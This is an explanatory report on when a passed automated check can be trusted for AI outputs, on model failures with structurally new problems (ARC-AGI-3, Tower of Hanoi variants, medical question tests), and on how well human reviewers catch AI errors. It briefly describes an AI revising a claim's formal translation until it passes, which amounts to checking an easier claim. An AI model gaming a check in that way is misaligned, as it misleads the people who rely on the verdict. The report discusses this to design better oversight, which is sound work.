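In a framework from November 2026, Eigner and colleagues set out where such a person should step in. They distinguish the claim an author makes, the formal version or program that a tool runs, and the tool's verdict. If the tool is reliable, its verdict is correct for what it ran, but a person has to judge whether that matches the author's claim. They call for human decisions at four points.

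They tried the automatic part on a small example, "The largest value of *x*e⁻ˣ for *x* ≥ 0 is 0.37." The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679. The claim is false if 0.37 is exact and true if it is rounded, so the system tested both readings. Lean and Wolfram Language, a program for symbolic mathematics, each refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one. MATLAB, a third program, was inconclusive on both. The table shows how the four decisions would apply to this claim. The mismatch in the third row is invented.

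| When | What the person decides | For the 0.37 claim |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | What the claims are and what would count as success | Whether to specify "rounded to two decimals" at the start |
| After the tools finish | Whether the system read each claim as intended | Whether the author meant the exact or the rounded value |
| After an audit compares the claims with what the tools ran | Whether to retry, accept a labelled mismatch, change the claim or stop | What to do if a tool had tested only values of *x* up to 10 |
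| At the end | Whether to accept the verdicts and what to change in the paper | Whether to print 1/e instead of 0.37 |

The system fixes the list of claims before any tool runs. Otherwise, an AI that keeps revising its translation until it passes could end up checking an easier claim. Each tool also gets its own translation from the original wording, so one tool's mistake isn't copied into the next.

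Eigner and colleagues acknowledge that the same AI system writes the versions for all three tools and may misread the claim the same way each time. The tools' agreement would then look like strong evidence for a claim the author never made. The trial was tiny and stopped before the audit, so it doesn't show how well people would make the four decisions, or how many they could handle in a release of 700 papers.

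### Conditions for relying on a pass

For a consequential output, a passed check is enough when all of these conditions hold:

- **Wrong answers almost never pass.** This has to remain true after thousands of attempts, including attempts by a system that has learned what the check rewards. Multiplication and proof kernels meet this condition, but a short list of tests usually doesn't.
- **Someone who knows the purpose has read the specification.** That includes its definitions and assumptions. For RSA-896 this takes a minute, while for the classification of finite simple groups it could take months.
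- **The check covers everything people will rely on.** A proof that software has no memory errors is enough for someone worried about crashes, but not for someone who needs the right dose. If the result depends on other new results, those need checks too.
- **Other people can repeat it.** They need the output, the specification and enough computing power. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, an ordinary machine ran out of memory. The author made no judgment until Anthropic lent one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

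None of the conditions depends on how the answer was found. Once someone has multiplied the factors and got the original number, a factorization from a model with a poor record is as good as one from a famous mathematician.

Most legal, medical and policy judgments have no such check, because nobody can specify in advance exactly what would make an answer correct. Software can still check parts of them. A program can confirm that a cited court decision exists and contains the quoted words, but a lawyer has to judge whether it applies to the client's dispute. A budget model can add up the cost of a housing benefit, but it can't determine who should receive it. Software could have compared the toddler's antibiotic dose with a recommended range, but a physician would still have had to decide whether that range was right for the child.

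## What makes a problem structurally new, and do models still fail on such problems?

Where no hard check exists, trust in an answer rests mainly on the system's record, and that record means little if the new problem works differently from the old ones. Such a problem is structurally new, meaning that its rules, its causes and effects, or the method it requires have changed. The familiar method would then give a wrong answer even if someone carried it out perfectly. If that method would still give the right answer, the problem is a familiar one, however long or oddly worded it is.

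### One puzzle in three versions

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, three pegs, A, B and C, stand in a row. Three disks are stacked on peg A with the largest at the bottom, and the other pegs are empty. The player has to move the stack to peg C, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The standard method takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for *n* disks, so three disks take seven.

| Version | What changes | Fewest moves | Does the standard method still work? |
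|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded | Three plates on three shelves | 7 | Yes |
| Longer | Ten disks | 1,023 | Yes, with more chances to slip |
| Rules changed | Disks may move only to a neighbouring peg | 26 | No |

Under the neighbouring-peg rule, the first, fourth and last of the seven standard moves are illegal because they take a disk directly from A to C. Puzzle enthusiasts know this variant, so a large model may well have seen it in training, in which case it isn't structurally new to that model.

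Length alone can cause failure. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) notes that if a model gets each move right with probability *p*, its probability of finishing the puzzle is about *p* raised to the number of moves. At 99.9% accuracy per move, a model would solve the three-disk puzzle 99% of the time but the ten-disk puzzle only 36% of the time. At the same accuracy, it would solve the 26-move version 97% of the time, so length would not explain why a model usually failed that version.

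A problem can also be difficult without being structurally new. Factoring RSA-896 was extremely hard, but the known methods worked. The toddler on dialysis was a short problem, but cause and effect had changed because the machine was clearing the drug. The required method can also change while the rules stay the same. If the three-disk Tower of Hanoi gains a fourth peg, the standard seven moves are still legal, but a player who must use the fewest moves needs only five. Finding the shortest solution for a tall stack requires dividing it differently.

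### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, tests whether AI agents can work out unfamiliar rules by putting them in simple two-dimensional games without instructions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the agent gets a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a set of legal actions at each step. The agent has to find out by trial what the objects are, what its actions do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize keeps some games hidden so that nobody can train a model to memorise them.

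The score compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with the number people needed when they first played it. An agent gets 100% if it finishes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. This is a demanding standard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

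The best verified score was 0.51% at launch. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised it to 7.8% in July. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Scores since then depend heavily on the harness, the software around a model that controls its tools and what information it keeps between requests. The September figures below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

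| Reported | Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which many people compared, come from different harnesses. The like-for-like rise, from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months, is still very large. When its reasoning was kept, Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize describes how Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking what was happening.

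### How much of a failure belongs to the model?

When OpenAI examined Sol's poor results, it found that the harness had been discarding the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. After OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old history instead of cutting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much.

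Memory mattered more than extra thinking for GPT-6 Astra too. Constantin notes that it scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none, when its reasoning was kept between steps. In the standard harness, it scored only 62.7% at the maximum setting.

Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol a harness that made it write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had already happened, and use it to plan. Sol scored 95% on the public games, compared with 13.3% for the same model in the standard harness. The method was somewhat generous, because when a game went badly, they ran it again at a higher setting and counted the better score.

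An agent can also keep its own records. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) ran a compressed open model for nine hours on one graphics card. The agent tested guesses about each game in short bursts of actions and saved confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard without any training on the test games.

These results make it risky to diagnose a model from its failures alone. In May, the ARC Prize Foundation studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the foundation attributed the scores to three patterns of faulty reasoning. OpenAI's finding doesn't refute that diagnosis, because it concerns a later model, but it suggests that investigators should first check what information was still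 available to the model when it went wrong.

The standard harness is still useful because it measures how well a model chooses which notes to carry forward, and some models seem to do this much better than others. Under the same conditions, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8%. François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. A hospital or law firm would also need to test the model in the harness its own staff will use.

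Even a perfect score on these games would be limited evidence about how models handle most consequential outputs. An agent in an ARC-AGI-3 game has no rules to rely on, so it has to explore, and every action gives it new evidence. When a physician asks a model for a dose, the model has to answer before anyone can see how the drug affects the patient, and the case may look routine. The games also require only basic knowledge, and people can solve all of them. The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 with tasks that require new ideas. AI systems have already produced new mathematics, but a proof checker could reject their failed attempts.

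### When a learned method stops working

Controlled experiments can change one feature of a problem at a time. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, to run functions backwards. Given a function's code and an output, the model had to find two inputs that produce that output. For example, a function might replace each digit with its remainder after division by 5. If the output is 23, the first digit must have been 2 or 7 and the second 3 or 8, so 23 and 78 are both right. Pang and Wang call this method derivation, as opposed to enumeration, which is guessing whole strings and trying them one by one.

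They trained the model on 18 functions using reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers, and tested it on six others. On these unseen functions, it scored about 90% and used derivation 85% of the time. Accuracy stayed above 80% when they asked for three to six answers instead of two, but fell to 6% on functions whose inputs and outputs had different lengths. On that test and two with longer outputs, the model used derivation less than half the time. In most failures, it kept listing guesses until it hit its length limit.

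So new functions alone did not break the method. In training, every input had been as long as its output, and the worst collapse came when the lengths differed. The model may also have chosen its approach too early. Before it had written any reasoning about the function, Pang and Wang could predict from its internal state whether it would derive or enumerate.

The model was capable of doing better. When half its training tasks used functions with only one possible input for each output, it used derivation almost twice as often on the altered tests and was much more accurate, even though those added tasks resembled the altered tests less than the original tasks did. Someone who knew only that the model had trained on "running functions backwards" could not have predicted which version would fail.

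### Right steps, wrong answer

*Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri, 2026) presents the Novel Operator Test, which uses logical operators with invented names. For example, "A BLIF B" is true only if A is true and B is false. The model gets the full definition and must evaluate a chain of up to ten operations. One operator, ZENT, is a control. It is the familiar "exclusive or" (true when exactly one input is true) under a new name.

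Claude Sonnet 4 made 31 errors on 450 chains of seven operations. In all 31, it worked through every step correctly, arrived at "true" and then gave "false" as its answer. When Rao and colleagues showed it the same working in a new conversation and asked for the last value, it got all 31 right. In a separate run, a prompt that made it look up each step in the definition reduced the errors from 34 in 300 to none.

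Novelty explains little of this failure. Eight of the 31 errors involved the ordinary "if–then" operator and ten involved ZENT, so more than half concerned familiar logic. The errors also nearly disappeared on chains of eight operations.

Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, gives better evidence of trouble with unfamiliar logic. On chains of eight, it was right 94.5% of the time with standard operators, 96% with ZENT and only 66.5% with the other invented names, so a new name alone did not lower its accuracy. The logic behind those other names was unusual but not unknown, since two of the operators are NOR and XNOR, which are standard in computing. GPT-4o and o3-mini, two older OpenAI models, scored at least 98% with every group of operators on chains of six to ten. All five models in the study are now out of date, so its results provide little evidence about current ones.

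### When the rules stay the same

Utsho and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, on nine kinds of puzzle. They made each puzzle harder by adding disks, constraints or required moves, and a program checked whether each step was legal. Accuracy was high on easy versions but dropped abruptly as difficulty increased, often by more than 50%. The models lost track of the state of the puzzle, broke its rules and gave wrong solutions confidently. Longer reasoning did not reliably help.

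These models are newer, though OpenAI and Google have since released stronger ones. But the rules stayed the same within each puzzle, so the experiment measured difficulty and length, not structural novelty.

Utsho and colleagues take an abrupt collapse as a sign that models match patterns, and expect real reasoning to decline gradually. Their own formula gives reason to doubt this. If a model makes each move with 99.9% accuracy, its chance of completing the Tower of Hanoi is 88% with seven disks, 36% with ten and under 2% with twelve. The model works the same way in each case, but every extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves it has to get right.

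Together, the three studies are weaker evidence of failure on new structures than their headline results suggest. The clearest case, Pang and Wang's, concerns a 7-billion-parameter model. Leading models in 2026 can learn unfamiliar rules when they have memory and feedback. It is much less clear how often they miss a changed rule when the problem looks ordinary and they have only one chance to answer.

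### Why these failures are easy to miss

A model that overlooks the neighbouring-peg rule might return the standard seven-move solution, which is correct for the usual puzzle. A reader who knows the Tower of Hanoi might approve it faster than the correct 26-move answer, which would look far too long. The mistake is in the choice of method, and no individual step stands out as wrong.

Rao and colleagues found something similar in Claude Sonnet 4. On chains of two operations, it made 14 errors with DREM, an operator that is true when both inputs match. All 14 wrong answers were what the ordinary "and" operator would have given. Replacing an unfamiliar rule with a familiar one produces a more plausible answer than a random slip might.

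Confidence scores may not expose the substitution, since calibration often gets worse on unfamiliar tasks. Reviewers who read the reasoning can also miss errors. In the 31 chains with correct steps, a reviewer who checked every step but skimmed the last line would have approved a wrong answer. Some failures are obvious, such as the endless guessing in Pang and Wang's experiment, but the toddler's antibiotic dose came with plausible working.

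### Is "trained domain" a usable boundary?

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the previous year's contest, argues that the reasoning of leading models is still tied to the knowledge their training covered. This gives some support to a rule of trusting a model within the domains it was trained on and being careful elsewhere. But leading developers don't publish their training data, so a hospital cannot look up whether a model has seen many cases of high-flow dialysis in small children.

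Secrecy also makes good results hard to interpret. The hidden ARC-AGI-3 games were new to GPT-6 Astra, but outsiders can't tell how much it had practiced on similar ones, so learning the rules of strange grid games may already have been a familiar kind of task.

Even with complete records, a domain label like "medicine" or "string functions" would be too coarse. It would be too generous in some cases and too strict in others. Pang and Wang's model fell from about 90% to 6% on tasks with the same format, while Astra did almost perfectly in games it had never seen.

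The set of problems that models fail on also changes quickly, so a list of things AI cannot do could be wrong within months. Under the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness, GPT-5.6 Sol's record score was 7.8% in July, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% in December. On the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the winning contest score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026.

"Trained domain" is therefore useful as a rough first guess about which answers to trust, but not as a rule. It is more practical for a specialist to ask which assumption the usual method depends on and whether it holds here, because that doesn't require knowing what was in the training data. For the toddler, the usual method assumed that failing kidneys would leave the drug in her body. A physician who knew the flow rate of her dialysis machine could have seen that this was false.

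## How can failures on structurally new problems be caught?

A specialist can recognise a structurally new problem by asking whether the usual assumptions hold, but most cases never reach a specialist. An organisation can also catch a failure before the system answers, after it answers but before anyone acts on the answer, or after someone has acted on it.

### Before the system answers

A novelty test compares a new case with the past cases on which the system has its record, and raises an alarm if the new one is too different. It has to look at combinations of measurements. Suppose that in a hospital's dialysis records, heavier patients usually have faster machine flows, with a correlation of 0.8. A standard measure called the Mahalanobis distance takes this pattern into account. If two measurements are *a* and *b* standard deviations from their averages and have correlation *r*, the distance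 is the square root of

(*a*² − 2*rab* + *b*²) ÷ (1 − *r*²)

A patient who is two standard deviations above average in both weight and flow has a distance of 2.1, which is unremarkable. A patient who is two standard deviations below average in weight and two above in flow, such as a small child on a machine running at high flow, has a distance of 6.3.

If the hospital flags every case more unusual than 99% of past ones, about 10 in every 1,000 ordinary cases will get a second look, and most of those will be harmless. The test also misses any change missing from the records. If nobody enters the machine's flow, the toddler on dialysis looks like any other small child with failing kidneys. New kinds of written problems are even harder to detect. A program can turn texts into lists of numbers and measure how far apart they are, but the neighbouring-peg Tower of Hanoi differs from the usual puzzle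 by one sentence, so it would probably count as familiar.

People can fill part of this gap by asking three questions.

| Question | Example of a "yes" for metformin renewals |
|---|---|
| Have the rules changed? | New guidance lowers the maximum dose for patients with reduced kidney function |
| Has the population changed? | The clinic starts treating dialysis patients |
| Has the goal changed? | A patient takes metformin for polycystic ovary syndrome, not diabetes |

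A "yes" or "don't know" sends the case to a specialist. A nurse who has answered "no" 500 times may stop thinking about the questions, so it is probably better to ask them once per batch of cases, and again whenever the guidance, the clinic or the software changes. The screen will still miss changes that nobody has noticed.

### Altering the problem

After the system answers a problem, a tester can change the problem in a way that should have a known effect on the answer, then ask again. If the two answers aren't related as expected, at least one is wrong, even if nobody knows which. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey co-written by the method's inventor, Tsong Yueh Chen, describes it as a way to test systems whose correct outputs are unknown or impractical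 to find.

For the toddler, a pharmacist could ask the assistant for the dose again with the dialysis flow cut to a quarter. Slower dialysis removes much less of the drug, so the dose should fall. If the assistant recommends 320–400 mg a day both times, it is probably ignoring the dialysis. Other changes, such as listing the laboratory results in a different order, should not change the dose.

The hard part is choosing what to expect. Zheng and colleagues warn that a weak expectation misses failures and an overly strong one raises false alarms. On a structurally new problem, the expectation may also be based on the old structure. A tester who assumed that failing kidneys always require a lower dose could have flagged the right dose for the toddler and passed the wrong one.

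Comparing a model's answers to original and altered versions of a problem also misses mistakes that the model makes consistently. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) reports 561,267 tests on GPT-4 and two open models, using language tasks with known answers. The original answer was wrong in about 37% of the tests, but the comparison raised an alarm in only about a quarter of those. A model that misunderstands a passage often misunderstands the reworded passage in the same way. When the researchers examined a sample of alarms by hand, 62% were real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was an alteration that changed the text too much or too little.

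These models are old, and many of the alterations were small, such as typing errors and synonyms. Reversing a condition tests more directly whether a model notices that the rules have changed. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) did this with questions about industrial equipment, based on 118 engineer-written rules. One question describes a chiller that is switched off but has drawn more than 5 kW for three hours, possibly because of its oil heater. With the comparison reversed, the chiller draws less than 5 kW, which needs no such explanation.

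De Silva and colleagues reversed the comparisons in all the rules and added the option "None of the above", which they treated as the only right answer. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of 29 models on the original questions. On the reversed ones, it kept the old answer 63% of the time and chose "None of the above" 21% of the time. Some of the old answers may still have been reasonable, since a badly calibrated sensor can read too low as well as too high. But the old answer would have to be reasonable on most of the questions to account for the result.

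### When the right answer is missing

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (JAMA Network Open, 2025), Bedi, Jiang and colleagues took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam. They replaced the right option in each with "None of the other answers", leaving the question text unchanged. A clinician confirmed that this was now the correct choice for 68 of them. All six models tested did worse on the altered versions, by 9 to 38 percentage points.

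In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) made nearly the same change to 1,259 MedQA questions and tested some newer models. They also asked the questions without answer options.

| Study | Model | Original options | Right option replaced | No options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedi and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | – |
| Bedi and colleagues | o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | – |
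| Bedi and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | – |
| Cocchieri and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | 83.1% | 41.7% | 83.1% |
| Cocchieri and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.4% | 58.1% | 88.5% |
| Cocchieri and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | 94.4% | 72.4% | 90.1% |

Bedi and colleagues had only 68 questions, so DeepSeek-R1's fall amounts to six answers, but Llama's results were almost the same in the larger study. Bedi and colleagues interpret the falls as a sign that models match patterns instead of reasoning. The last column suggests a narrower explanation, that the models have more trouble rejecting a list of options than working out the medicine. GPT-5-mini answered 90% of the questions correctly when it saw no options, so in many cases it probably knew the answer, failed to find it on the list and picked something else anyway. Cocchieri and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini and Gemini at low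 reasoning effort, and more effort might have helped.

This weakness matters for new diseases, because the right diagnosis is missing from every list the system has learned. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would avoid choosing a wrong answer when the right one was missing. It used difficult real cases from a medical journal, removed the right option and left three wrong ones. When "None of the above" was added, GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since replaced, chose it about half the time. The model chose "I don't know" 25% of the time when that was offered instead, and "I need assistance" only 20% of the time. When offered both "None of the above" and "I don't know", it chose "I don't know" in fewer than 1% of cases.

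A multiple-choice test may push a model to guess more than a real consultation would, but a hospital still shouldn't assume that a system will request help just because its instructions allow it. The hospital can run the same test on any new model by removing the right answers from old cases and counting how often the model flags that the right answer is missing.

### Invariants, second methods and predictions

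An invariant is a fact about a problem that stays true whatever method someone uses to solve it. In the neighbouring-peg Tower of Hanoi, if the pegs are numbered 0, 1 and 2, the positions of the three disks add up to 0 at the start and must add up to 6 at the end. Each move takes one disk to a neighbouring peg and so changes the total by exactly 1, which means any solution must have an even number of moves. This shows that the familiar seven-move answer is wrong without anyone having to find the right one. A wrong answer with eight moves would still pass, because satisfying an invariant doesn't prove an answer right.

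Conservation laws are invariants too. The toddler's dialysis machine ran at about 1.39 litres an hour, or 33 litres a day. If her physicians want an average of 20 mg of the drug in each litre of blood, and the drug passes freely through the filter, the machine alone would remove about 670 mg a day. She would need at least that much to hold the level steady, so a daily dose of 320–400 mg is too low, even if the equations used to calculate it look right.

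Another option is to solve the problem again by a different method, starting from the original case rather than the model's summary. A short program can search all 27 arrangements of the three disks and find that the shortest legal solution takes 26 moves. Asking the same model several more times is a weaker test because it can leave a shared systematic error unchanged, as Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*. A different method can share an error too, since the search will also return seven moves if the programmer forgets the neighbouring-peg rule.

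An auditor who checks only the reasoning has a similar problem. In *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026), one model checked whether another's steps supported its conclusion, without knowing the right answer. On school mathematics, a wrong hint from the user lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 96.2% to 90.2%, and revising after the audit raised it to 96.6%. The audit helped because the model had often worked out the right answer and then given the user's. It would help less with a dose calculation that follows correctly from the false assumption that the drug leaves the body slowly.

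The physician can test that assumption with a prediction. Suppose the drug spreads through 3 litres of fluid in the toddler's body. If dialysis clears 1.39 litres an hour, about 6% of a dose will remain after six hours. If failing kidneys had cut her clearance to 0.2 litres an hour, about 67% would remain. One blood test would show which is closer to the truth. The physician should write the prediction down beforehand, because a surprising result is easy to explain away. A prediction that is the same under both assumptions, such as "the drug level will fall", would not help.

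### After the system answers

An organisation can first run a system in parallel, recording its answers while people make the real decisions. Disagreements between the two point to possible failures. This does no harm, but it misses cases where the staff make the same mistake as the system, and kinds of case that don't come up during the trial. If a new kind appears once in 2,000 cases, a trial of 1,000 cases has only a 39% chance of including one.

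When the system starts to affect decisions, people can take small, reversible steps. The toddler's physician could give one dose, measure the drug level and adjust the next. Cai and colleagues describe how later steps often stay consistent with an early mistake and reinforce it, so if the level is wrong, the physician has to reconsider the assumptions behind the dose as well as the dose itself. Small steps work less well when the first one is already harmful. A child with a severe infection, for example, may not be able to wait six hours on a dose that is too low.

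Random audits find errors that raised no alarm at the time. They should include high-confidence answers too. But a clean audit is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose an auditor finds no errors in 300 randomly chosen cases. The highest error rate that would still produce such a clean sample 5% of the time is the *p* that satisfies

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

This gives an upper 95% bound, *p*, of about 1% on the error rate. Dividing 3 by the number of cases approximates this bound.

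Now suppose one case in 1,000 is of a new kind that the system always gets wrong, and it gets every other case right. Its error rate is 0.1%, well below the bound. The sample of 300 had only a 26% chance of including any of the new cases, and the auditor would need a sample of about 3,000 to have a 95% chance. The overall rate also doesn't show that the system is wrong about every one of these patients, which is what matters most to them.

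A novelty test can make the audit more efficient. If 1 case in 1,000 is structurally new, and half of these fall among the 1% of cases that the test ranks as most unusual, they make up 5% of that group. A random sample of 60 cases from the group would then have about a 95% chance of including at least one. The auditor should use the remaining time to check random cases from outside the group, because the other half of the new cases are there.

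An auditor who shares the system's assumptions may approve a wrong answer. Outcome monitoring avoids this by tracking what happened to people afterwards, such as how many returned to hospital. It can detect errors that no reader would recognise, but only after some of the harm has occurred. It also misses patients who go to a different hospital or whose condition worsens years later.

### A new disease reaches a triage system

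In a hypothetical emergency department, an AI system reads the nurse's notes and decides who needs urgent care and who can go home. A new virus arrives that causes a cough and a mild fever, and two days later some patients' oxygen levels fall dangerously. Five infected patients come in the first week, and the number doubles each week. The system classifies them all as having colds and sends them home, and 40% return within three days needing oxygen.

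A model that diagnoses a cold probably wouldn't mention that the illness might be something new. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that researchers at Mass General Brigham gave 21 models 29 clinical cases, revealed in stages, during 2025. The models consistently settled on a single diagnosis too early, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models (LLMs) performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty* (2026). Some models are more cautious than others. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), which tested models on cancer care, found that GPT-5.5 overreached unsafely or committed too early on 20.6% of items, compared with 4–8% for seven more cautious models.

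Most of the checks would find nothing in the first two weeks, when 15 infected patients go home.

| Method | Result in the first two weeks |
|---|---|
| Parallel running before launch | No alarm, because the virus had not arrived |
| Novelty test on each patient | No alarm, because coughs and mild fevers are common |
| Human screen | An alarm only if someone has heard about an outbreak |
| Altered versions | No alarm: rewording the notes changes nothing, and adding chest pain makes the case more urgent, as it should |
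| Second opinion from a physician | Probably also "a cold" |
| Random audit of 5% of cases | A 54% chance of including an infected patient, whose file looks like a cold |
| Outcome monitoring | An alarm in the second week, if the hospital tracks the right outcome |

How soon the problem is detected depends heavily on which outcome is counted. Suppose that in a normal week, 18 of the patients sent home return within three days for any reason. In the second week the virus adds four, and 22 returns look like ordinary variation. The weekly total doesn't stand out clearly until the fourth week, when it reaches about 34. But if only one patient a week normally goes home with a cold and returns needing oxygen, the same four patients raise that count from one to five. Chance alone would produce five or more in fewer than one week in 250. With the narrower count, the problem is detectable after 15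 infected patients instead of 75.

The hospital could do better with a prediction and a reversible step. If the illness is a cold, the patient's oxygen should still be normal two days later. A nurse could lend each patient with a cough an oxygen meter and phone for a reading every day. In the first week, the nurse would probably find two patients with falling oxygen, early enough to bring them back. The calls would also take staff time for every ordinary cold, so a hospital might only do this when it first uses the system or when there are reports of an outbreak.

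After the alarm, the system's good record on coughs no longer applies, because none of the patients in that record had the virus. Physicians would have to take over those cases until they understood the disease and had tested the system on it.

### When every checker misreads the problem

Several of these checks fail together because they all start from the question of which known illness best fits the symptoms. The physician, the auditor and the AI system agree on a cold, which is a good answer to that question, but the right question was whether this was a known illness at all.

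This is an extreme form of correlated errors. An answer based on the shared misreading passes every check as easily as a correct one, so any number of approvals adds no evidence that the answer is right.

Sometimes a person outside the chain of checks can catch a failure because they know what was wanted. Suppose a patient near the end of life has asked for comfort and no further treatment of infections, but nobody has recorded the request. An AI system recommends an antibiotic, a second model confirms the dose and a pharmacist recalculates it. The dose is correct and the infection would probably clear up, so the outcome would look like a success. Only the patient, or a relative who heard the request, can point out that the patient didn't want the infection treated.

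With the new virus, nobody knows the right answer at first, so the hospital has to learn it from what happens to the patients. Somebody has to connect the patients who return with the system's decisions to send them home, and have the authority to stop it from sending more patients home. When a decision can't be undone, the outcome comes too late to help that patient, so anyone who might know what was meant needs to see the system's answer before people act on it.

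## How often do human reviewers catch AI mistakes?

Reviewing an AI answer before anyone acts on it prevents harm only if the reviewer notices when the answer is wrong. The worked example in earlier sections used an assumed rate, with reviewers correcting 60% of wrong outputs. In experiments where researchers deliberately gave professionals wrong advice, the rate was sometimes far lower, although those experiments differ from everyday work in important ways.

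### Radiologists and misleading suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the system was simulated. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI in diagnosis.

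| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column gives the catch rates. Even the most experienced radiologists corrected fewer than half of the wrong ratings.

The fall from about 80% to 20% probably overstates the harm the wrong suggestions did. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the study had no comparison with radiologists working without AI. Correct suggestions may have raised the scores in the first column, and the radiologists might have misjudged some of the 12 mammograms anyway. Sánchez adds that no patient's care depended on the ratings, and that products in clinical use make far fewer errors than 12 in 40.

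In a smaller study by Taib and colleagues, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Sánchez reports that on cases where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that readers with the AI looked at these cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. So part of the problem was where the readers looked, before they made any judgment about the AI's answer.

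Those cases also included an unusually high share of AI errors, and a screening service can miss some cancers this way and still find more overall. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 participants, also described by Sánchez, AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the usual reading by two people, with no increase in false alarms.

### Physicians and nurses

Written advice can mislead physicians too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half got the recommendations unaltered, and the other half got versions with deliberate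 errors in three of the six cases.

Physicians with the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 11.6 percentage points. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). First-choice diagnoses were correct 90.5% of the time with the unaltered advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice.

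These averages understate the effect, because half of the second group's cases came with sound advice. If that group did as well as the other on those three cases, its first-choice diagnosis was right only about 62% of the time on the three with errors. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of those correct diagnoses came from physicians who never saw the error. Sánchez points out that the trial had no comparison group of physicians who hadn't taken the course. The course didn't prevent the problem, but it may have reduced it.

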